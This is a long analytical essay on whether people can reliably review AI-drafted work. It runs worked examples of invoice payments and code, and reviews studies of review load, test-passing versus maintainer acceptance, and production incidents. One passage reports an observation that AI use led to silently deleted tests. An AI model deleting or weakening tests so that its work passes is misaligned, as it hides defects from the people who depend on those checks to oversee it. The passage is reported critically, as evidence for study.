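Carelessness in human work often leaves visible traces, such as a missing date, a column that doesn't line up or a name spelled two ways. Reviewers use these traces to decide where to look. Suppose a firm's staff prepare 100 payments by hand and ten are wrong. Eight of the ten look untidy, and so do 12 of the correct ones. A clerk with time to check 20 payments can pick the untidy ones and find eight errors. If an AI system makes the same number of errors but all its payments look equally neat, she has to choose 20 at random and will find two errors on average instead of eight.

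It is plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but there is less direct evidence for this than for automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it found had tested this explanation.

The closest evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, summarises the results. Explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong.

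The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more likely to accept it. Xu suggests that experts check the explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as evidence. So persuasive text does the most harm to reviewers who know little about the subject. The study tested explanations, though, so its findings may not apply to a tidy invoice record, which usually comes without one.

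### A person and an AI as two safeguards

Some researchers argue that a person and an AI system can be reliable together even if neither is reliable alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory where a person finds 80 percent of the hazards and an AI system finds 60 percent. The person misses 20 percent and the AI 40 percent, so both miss 8 percent of the hazards (0.2 × 0.4), and together they find 92 percent. If the person is tired and finds only half of the hazards, adding an AI that finds 70 percent raises the total to 85 percent.

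Radpour has good reasons to expect people and AI systems to make different mistakes. AI systems don't get tired, and they don't get used to a danger after months of routine work. The paper also cites a medical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent when doctors had AI support. But the 8 percent figure holds only if the errors are independent and every disagreement between the person and the AI is resolved correctly.

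The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the clerk and the AI system each assign an invoice to an account, with the same accuracies and independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 48% | 32% |
| Clerk wrong | 12% | 8% |

The clerk and the AI disagree about whether an account is correct on 44 percent of invoices, and someone has to decide each time which is right. If the clerk always prevails, accuracy is 80 percent, the same as without the AI. If a coin toss decides, it is 70 percent. About 73 percent of the disagreements have to be settled correctly to match the clerk working alone, and all of them to reach 92 percent. This is less of a problem in Radpour's laboratory, because people can look into any hazard that either reports and a false alarm takes only some time to check, whereas two different account codes can't both be accepted.

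Reviewers can reject an AI system's good answers because they distrust it, as well as accept its bad ones through automation bias. In the 2024 trial of physicians mentioned above, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians with access to it scored only two points higher than those without. Physicians with access must often have kept a worse answer when the model could have given them a better one.

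The first condition, independence, can fail because some invoices are harder than others, which is also why it can fail between the steps of a workflow. In the extreme case, the AI gets wrong every invoice that the clerk gets wrong. Both then fail on 20 percent of the invoices instead of 8, which is no better than the clerk working alone.

Reading the AI's answer first can do more damage than shared difficulty, because it changes the clerk's own judgement. Suppose the AI is wrong on 40 percent of the invoices, and she accepts half of those wrong answers without thinking about them. She judges the other half as well as she would alone, wrongly approving a fifth of them, and accepts all the correct answers. In total, 24 percent of the invoices end up wrong, compared with 20 percent if she worked alone. With these error rates, she does worse with the AI than alone if she accepts more than 37.5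 percent of its errors without thinking.

In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both clinicians and lay people did worse if they saw its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI, even physicians deferred more when they saw the suggestion before forming their own view, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. The same physicians had otherwise resisted wrong advice well, so their independence depended partly on when they saw the suggestion.

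Radpour accepts that when people defer uncritically to an AI, their errors become correlated with its errors, and calls this the most dangerous situation. The argument works best when the person judges first and the AI checks afterwards. An AI draft reverses that order. The clerk at the invoice firm, for example, sees a completed payment before she opens the invoice. A later section considers workflows that avoid this reversal.

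Adding more AI reviewers doesn't restore independence either, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. They argue that a human reviewer's mistakes are less likely to match those of an AI drafter, but that this advantage shrinks if the reviewer starts from the AI's answer.

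## Does the time saved on drafting survive checking and repair?

A firm can accept an imperfect reviewer if the time AI drafts save is worth more than the missed errors cost. Suppose the invoice firm's clerk needs 10 minutes to prepare a payment by hand, 2 minutes to check one the AI system prepared, and 8 minutes to repair it if she finds a defect. The system's four steps are each 95 percent accurate, so 18.5 percent of the payments it prepares are defective, and she catches 70 percent of those.

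### The net saving on one invoice

The net saving is the time the work would take by hand, minus checking time, minus the expected repair of caught defects, minus the expected loss from escapes, plus the loss that errors in hand-made work would have caused:

net saving = *H* − *V* − *qdR* − *q*(1 − *d*)*c* + *hc*

*H* is the time the work takes by hand, *V* is the checking time, *R* is the repair time and *c* is the time lost to an escape, all in minutes. *q* is the share of drafts with a defect, *d* is the share of those defects that checking catches, and *h* is the share of hand-made payments that would have gone out wrong.

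If hand-made payments are never wrong, the AI draft saves 10 − 2 − 1.04 − 0.0555*c* minutes, where *c* is the number of minutes lost to each escape. The saving is about 7 minutes before counting escapes, and the draft still saves time overall if each escape loses the firm less than about 125 minutes. If 2 percent of hand-made payments are also wrong, that limit rises to about 196 minutes, because some of the losses would have happened anyway.

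The 125 minutes is an average over all escapes, including the harmless ones. If one escape in five causes a production failure, each failure can take up to about ten and a half hours of work. The firm saves 116 hours of clerks' time a week, worth about €4,600 at €40 an hour. Losing one payment of €5,000 a week would exceed that saving.

More checking makes sense when defects that reach production are expensive. Suppose two more minutes of checking finds 70 percent of the defects that the first two minutes missed.

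| Checking per invoice | Escapes per 1,000 invoices | Minutes saved per invoice, before escapes | AI draft pays if an escape costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 10.0 | 54 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 56 | 7.0 | 125 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 17 | 4.7 | 279 minutes |

The firm does best with no checking if a missed error loses it less than about 23 minutes, with two minutes of checking if the loss is between 23 and 60 minutes, and with four minutes if the loss is greater. A firm that finds its AI drafts don't save time may therefore just be checking them too little.

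The saving also depends heavily on how long the work takes by hand. If the clerk could prepare a payment in 4 minutes instead of 10, the two-minute check and the repairs would use up three quarters of the saving, and the draft would save time overall only if each error that got past the check added less than about 17 minutes of work.

The formula leaves out the price of the AI system and the time a person spends instructing it and waiting for it. Lijo includes that time in his model. It hardly matters for invoices, which the system processes by itself, but it can be large for a programmer directing an AI agent.

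A firm that tracks only working hours will count the 7 minutes saved but not the defects that reviewers miss, so careless checking looks like higher productivity until those defects cause losses. Lijo proves that in his model, trusting the AI too much never makes a reviewer slower, however checking time affects the chance of finding a defect.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a ratio called the *verification tax*, the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the drafts. At the invoice firm, checking and repair cost about €2 per invoice, so if the AI system costs 5 cents per invoice, the ratio is about 40. The firm could reduce it to zero by not checking anything, but then 185 wrong payments would go out each week instead of 56. The paper warns against this and recommends lowering the cost of checking while keeping reliability the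 same.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, which measures AI time horizons, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers thought it had made them faster.

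The developers timed each task as a whole, so the result includes any checking and repair they did before finishing. It doesn't include time lost to defects found later. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to be careful with people's own estimates of the time they save.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the original developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original group and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one.

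METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

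In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest increase in value of any group. They may have been more realistic, or just more cautious.

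### The queue in front of the reviewer

Even if each draft saves time, drafts can arrive faster than anyone can check them. The clerk spends an average of about 3 minutes on each invoice, including repairs, so she can deal with 20 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes drafts in order, they arrive at random moments, and the time each one needs varies widely around an average *s*. The average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its check is then

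*W* = *s*/(1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the time the reviewer is busy.

| Drafts per hour | Clerk busy | Average time until the check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours |

Going from 10 drafts an hour to 16 adds 9 minutes to the average wait, while going from 19 to 19.8 adds four hours. The clerk needs idle time to catch up after a busy spell or a difficult invoice, and near full capacity she has almost none. If every check took the same time, drafts would wait half as long for her to start, but the wait would still grow steeply. Above 20 drafts an hour, the queue grows without limit.

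The firm could easily end up with a growing backlog. Processing 1,000 invoices a week takes 167 hours by hand, more than four full-time jobs, and about 51 hours with AI drafts. If the firm kept only one clerk on a 40-hour week, she could finish about 790 invoices, and the backlog would grow by 210 a week. With two clerks, each would be busy 63 percent of the time.

The firm can accept the delay, hire the second clerk, or check less. Checking less is the cheapest option in the short run. If the catch rate follows the curve in Lijo's model, the single clerk could just about check all 1,000 invoices by spending a minute and a half on each instead of two minutes. Escaped errors would rise from 56 to about 75 a week, and nobody would notice straight away.

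### A company that doubled its code submissions

One software company used all three options. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

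Submissions per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute part of this increase, about 1.46 times, to AI, after comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools and allowing for changes that affected the whole company. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 to 18 percent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

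The number of developers acting as reviewers grew 1.5-fold, while total submissions grew 3.1-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth also took longer to merge. Before the increase, they took more than about 63 hours from the first change to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

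Human review also declined. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

Quality did not visibly decline. The *revert rate*, the share of submissions that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate slipped from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and AI-written submissions merged as often as comparable others. By one estimate, bug fixes increased 2.6 times and submissions overall 1.8 times, which could mean that the new code needed more repair. But in the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix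 to the same project than a new feature.

This finding and the flat revert rate are evidence against the simple view that quality collapses once people review less. But as He and colleagues say, the company may have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written, and reverts and quick fixes don't capture service outages, code that is hard to maintain, or defects that surface only months later.

The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Adoption raised output by about 44 percent in repositories started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

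Thin review is common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for much of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had helped write the code.

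### Code written and software released

Developers can submit more code without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

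The increase in output was smaller at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers submitted about 150 percent more pull requests and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a version of Kremer's O-ring argument, in which the human stages limit what the faster stages can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and zero would mean not at all. In a simplified model with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, output is

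*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*B*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the output of the AI stage and *B* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *B* stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. If *A* became infinite, output would still rise by only 26 percent. A firm in this position gains almost nothing from faster drafts and a lot from making the human stage more productive.

The study doesn't show how much of the shortfall review causes. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users. Releases are also a rough measure of output, since one release may contain more improvements than it used to.

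Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Work passed on to colleagues

When one person saves time by drafting with AI, the time spent checking and repairing the draft is often someone else's. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or about 19 percent, described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI text with a request to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

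*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) gave the popular name *workslop* to AI-generated work that looks good but does too little to advance the task. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees in September 2025. About 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each case.

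BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent of employees who received workslop. The average across all employees is about $75 per month.

Even that figure does not isolate the additional cost of AI. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey did not establish what respondents would have received without AI, and that people who send poor AI work might have sent poor work anyway. In support of this objection, Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist who worked on the survey, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the nearly two hours per case is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If people would have received as many poor documents without AI,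 its additional cost is about a sixth of the published figure, or $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million.

Collins adds that the survey asked about bad AI work people had received but not about good AI work, so it can't show whether AI saves or wastes time overall. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had produced the work. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a product it presents as a remedy.

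The senders were describing their own work, so their answers are harder to dismiss as guesswork. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53 percent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. They mostly blamed having too much to do. If they are right, a firm that cuts staff because drafting has become faster may get worse drafts as well as a longer review queue.

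*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Technical staff who evaluated coding agents said the agents had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. In the wider survey, 55 percent of those who answered had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73 percent among team leads and 50 percent among other staff.

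These answers suggest that AI saves far more time than it takes from colleagues, but both figures are people's own estimates and come from different groups of respondents. In JetBrains' records, engineers made only about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as much AI as usual, measured by the text sent to and from the models. Some of the use that didn't lead to commits may have been valuable, since respondents also used the agents for research, planning and data analysis. But when Agarwal and colleagues asked about the causes of lost time, about half of the substantive answers were about wrong or low-quality output, and 18 percent were about verifying it.

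## What does the record of AI-written software in production show?

Software ought to be the easiest field in which to find out whether AI drafts cause more production failures, because companies keep unusually detailed records of what happens to code after someone approves it, including later changes, test runs, releases and outages. These records show that AI-written code often passes its tests without being fit to use, but it is much less clear from them whether it fails more often in production than human-written code.

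### One change from prompt to live service

Suppose a programmer at the invoice firm asks an AI agent to make the payment software take the discounts that some suppliers offer for early payment. The agent writes code with four defects. When a discount deadline falls on a Saturday, the software pays that day, but the bank processes the payment on Monday and the supplier refuses the discount. When two copies of the payment program check the same invoice at the same moment, both find it unpaid and pay it. The new code stores amounts in euros instead of cents, so the firm's separate cash-forecasting program reads a €1,000 payment as €10. When the bank rejects a payment, the code discards the error message and marks the invoice as paid.

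None of these defects stops the program from running, so the agent gets no obvious sign that anything is wrong. The table shows how each one could become apparent later.

| Defect | Tests find it if | A reviewer finds it if | In operation it appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend deadline | a test uses a Saturday | she knows how the bank treats weekends | refused discounts |
| Colliding processes | a test runs two copies at once | she asks what two copies would do | double payments on busy days |
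| Changed data format | a test runs both programs together | she knows what else reads the amounts | forecasts that are far too low |
| Swallowed error | a test simulates a rejected payment | she reads how the code handles errors | complaints from unpaid suppliers |

Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent often writes the tests too, and if it overlooked weekends in the code, it will probably overlook them in the tests. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece, points out that tests can run every branch of a checkout program without checking that a customer who pays in a second currency pays the right amount. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, Gene Kim writes that he has seen AI use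 lead to silently deleted tests.

Reviewers read the code without seeing it run. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a study by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. It lists edge cases, concurrency (several processes running at once), outdated calls to other software and complicated state changes as the weak spots of AI-written code, and says a reviewer scanning a pull request has little chance of spotting them. That seems too pessimistic about the swallowed error, which is visible in the code, but about right for the collision.

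Firms commonly rerun the tests when they merge the change, which can reveal a clash with a colleague's recent change. The tests would not reveal a problem that the new data format causes in the forecasting program if that program has its own code and tests.

Some firms then release a change to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. If the invoice firm tried the new code on a tenth of its invoices, the forecasts would soon look odd, but there would be almost no collisions. A collision requires two copies working at once, so its frequency grows roughly with the square of the traffic. If the full load would produce ten double payments a week, a tenth of the load would produce about one in ten weeks. Once everyone uses the software, monitoring can count errors and flag strange values, but it can't count rejected payments if the code discards them.

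### Passing the tests and being usable

METR (2026) measured how reliably passing automated tests indicates that an AI-written patch (a proposed code change) is good. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that grades each patch by running tests on it. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to the second half of 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

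The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR scored the models relative to this rate, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scored 50 percent. Even on this scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which their patches passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' patches that passed.

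The reasons for rejection varied in seriousness. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. An untidy patch may never cause a production failure, so the rejection of half the patches doesn't mean that half were defective in ways that matter to users. The faults became milder over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers found more patches that passed without doing what they should. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

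As METR says, the comparison with human developers is unfair, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their patches after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches.

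Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they can be too strict for a different solution. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

The study doesn't establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a margin of error several times as large. Only 68 percent of the human-written patches passed a second review, though all of them had passed a real one before, so a maintainer's approval is a noisy signal even when no AI is involved.

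Companies also merge a smaller share of the changes that agents write than of those that people write. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report, gives figures from LinearB, which sells tools for software teams and analysed 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations. The best organisations merged 79 percent of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92 percent of people's. Weaker organisations merged 37 percent of agents' pull requests. Some of the unmerged code may be good, because agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review, and often nobody was responsible for getting them merged.

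### Keeping a program working for months

A patch can work today but make the next change harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tests for this by having AI agents develop the same program over many rounds. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later.

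In each round, an "architect" agent looks at the tests that the code still fails and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. An outside system then runs the tests before the next round begins, for up to 20 rounds. Each round builds on the code from earlier rounds, so the programmer's bad decisions can cause problems later.

After each round the code gets a score *a*. If it passes more tests than at the start, *a* is the share of the gap to the later version that it has closed. If it passes fewer, *a* is negative and equals the share of the original passes that it has lost. Suppose the old version passes 60 tests and the later one 100. Code that passes 80 scores 0.5, and code that passes 45 scores −0.25. The overall score is a weighted average over the rounds:

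*e* = Σ*γ*ⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σ*γ*ⁱ

With *γ* = 1, every round counts equally, and a larger *γ* gives later rounds more weight. An agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 both average 0.6 when *γ* = 1. With *γ* = 2, the second agent gets 0.77 and the first still gets 0.6. As *γ* increased, models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI dropped in the ranking of 20 models, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

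Most models avoided *regressions*, changes that make a previously passing test fail, in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided them in more than half. By the product rule, an agent with a 25 percent chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression breaks something in about 7 percent of rounds, which would look like a good record to anyone judging the rounds one at a time.

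Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds, but this was true of only 12 of the 20 models, which could easily be due to chance. Their comparison of coding style is firmer. On tasks the agents solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions such as naming and line length better than the human developers had, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for the complexity of the code's logic. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues think the developers' extra lines add structure that helps later, though some may be work that no test required.

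But every regression in this benchmark is, by definition, detected by a test, so a normal team would see the failure and hold back the change before it reached production. The rules also barred both agents from running tests themselves, although programming agents routinely do so. The benchmark therefore measures how readily agents break working code, and a company's risk depends on how much of that breakage its tests would miss. The models were also improving quickly. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same developer, and those released in 2026 had made the largest gains.

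### Delivery speed and stability

The best evidence from the field comes from studies that follow the same developers before and after they adopt AI, but few of these studies measure defects. The study of 802 developers found no visible decline in quality. Demirer and colleagues measured output instead.

The DORA report, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, covers far more organisations. DORA measures a team's *throughput* by how often it deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach production and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measures *instability* by the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share made only because of an incident in production.

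In 2024, DORA found that heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. An increase in deployments alone does not explain the instability, because both measures of it are ratios. A team that goes from 100 to 200 deployments a month and from five to ten failures still has a 5 percent failure rate. Google Cloud argues that faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process, so teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback become less stable as the volume of changes grows.

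DORA writes that AI "increases" instability, which is a stronger claim than a single survey can support. The survey compares people who use AI more with people who use it less, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the pressure to release quickly. The answers are all self-reported. The effects are also small, on a chart whose scale ends at 0.2 standard deviations. Heavier AI use was also associated with better product performance and higher reported code quality. A team can have both better-looking code and more failed deployments, as the New Relic study also suggests.

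A June 2026 report by the same research group on the financial return from AI describes an early dip in productivity and stability as a normal phase, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese news article. In this account, people are still learning, they have more output to check, and testing and approval haven't yet caught up with the volume of code. That may be right, but Google sells AI tools and benefits if people believe the trouble is temporary. If it is, teams that adopted AI early should by now be more stable than they were before.

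### What "linked to AI" means in a survey

The most alarming figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, and 81 percent said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Qodo, which sells code review, put the share at 89 percent in a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports that AI code had directly caused a complete outage at one organisation in four.

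These percentages are the shares of organisations that had at least one incident, and large organisations make many changes. If a company releases 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 6,000 causes an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (5,999/6,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 81 percent. The Undo figure is therefore compatible both with AI-assisted code that is extremely reliable and with code that fails every week. Undo's respondents worked at large US and British companies with complex, mission-critical software, where incidents are especially costly and no doubt memorable.

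An incident "linked to AI" was also not necessarily caused by AI. Suppose AI helped to write 60 percent of a company's changes, and the company had five incidents. If AI-assisted changes were as risky as the others, the chance that all five incidents came from the others would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. So about 99 percent of such companies could truthfully report an AI-linked incident even though AI had added no risk. To show cause, a survey would have to establish that the incident would not have happened if a person had done the same work, which respondents can rarely know. They may know only that an AI tool wrote some of the code in the change, while the fault lay in an unclear request or a missing test.

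Another survey shows why such figures don't establish cause and effect. Aikido, a security company, found that 64 percent of organisations with one or two security tools had had an incident, compared with 90 percent of those with six to nine, ITPro reports. The tools are unlikely to have caused the incidents. Larger organisations have more tools and more code to attack, extra tools detect incidents that others miss, and some organisations buy tools because they have had an incident.

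The leaders in Undo's survey also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. Ninety-three percent said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misidentify the cause of a problem. If so, AI can prolong production failures as well as cause them. But Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figures from before the companies used AI, when debugging also took up much of a programmer's week, so these figures don't show how much AI has changed the work.

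Leaders in New Relic's study rated AI-written code above their own staff's at review, but said production incidents had increased over the past year. New Relic also claims that AI-generated code introduces almost twice as many critical runtime issues as human code that has passed peer review. Help Net Security's article on the study doesn't say how New Relic counted these issues or how many people took part. Most of the teams said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line. If the AI code in the comparison hadn't been reviewed, the difference could come from the missing review as much as from AI having written the code.

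### Incidents per change

Counting incidents without counting changes can make safer work look more dangerous. Suppose the invoice firm's programmers release 1,000 changes a year and ten cause incidents, a failure rate of 1 percent. If AI lets them release 2,000 changes and 15 cause incidents, the rate falls to 0.75 percent while the number of incidents rises by half. The number matters to the firm's suppliers, who suffer from every incident, but only the rate can show whether the changes have become riskier.

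The volume of changes has grown much more on some teams than on others. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that builds and tests software automatically, analysed 28 million runs and found that average activity rose 59 percent in a year, while the median team's activity rose only 4 percent. Extra work might explain extra incidents on a team whose activity grew sharply, but not on the median team.

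Faros AI, which sells analytics for engineering departments, has the most worrying figure with a proper denominator. According to Entrepreneur, Faros's 2026 report found that a merged change had become more than three times as likely to cause a production incident. The report draws on two years of data from about 22,000 developers.

However, pull requests vary in size, so incidents per pull request could mislead in either direction, depending on the team. According to ETN, LinearB found that large AI-assisted changes were 2.6 times as big as comparable ones without AI, and a bigger change has more places to go wrong. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites an earlier analysis by the company that found 21 percent more completed tasks and 98 percent more merged pull requests, or about 64 percent more pull requests per task. Splitting work into smaller pieces would lower the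 number of incidents per pull request.

Still, larger changes alone would probably not explain a threefold increase. Review also weakened over the same two years. Entrepreneur reports that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31 percent. Companies may also have become better at recording incidents and tracing them to a change. The rest of the increase may well reflect a real rise in risk, but the flat revert rate at the company with 802 developers suggests that this rise is not universal.

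### Signs that quality has held up

Some vendors' data show improvement, though these vendors also have products to sell. Opsera (2026), which sells a software delivery platform, studied more than 250,000 developers and reports that AI raised the share of tests that passed and reduced the number of bugs that reached production. In the same data, duplicated code rose from 10.5 to 13.5 percent, and AI-written code had 15 to 18 percent more security vulnerabilities per line than human code. These findings can all be true, because duplicated code may work until someone fixes a defect in one copy and forgets the other, and ordinary tests don't check for security vulnerabilities.

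CircleCI's later figures suggest that teams are adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an issue of the company's newsletter, describes software delivery at the beginning of 2026 as overwhelmed by oversized changes and broken builds. By August, in data from more than 22 million runs, the success rate on main branches, the shared versions that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were running more checks each time and repairing broken main branches sooner. This fits the idea of an early dip, although the recovery could have other causes, including better models.

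This is still evidence about the stage before production. A run on the main branch fails when a check catches a defect, so a successful run shows only that no check caught one. The success rate could also have risen because teams made their tests easier to pass, though running more checks would tend to lower it. The newsletter also reports that activity had grown 40 percent since the first quarter on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, but only 17 percent on main branches. Much of the additional AI-written code was therefore not yet close to causing either benefit or harm.

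### Data that would settle the question

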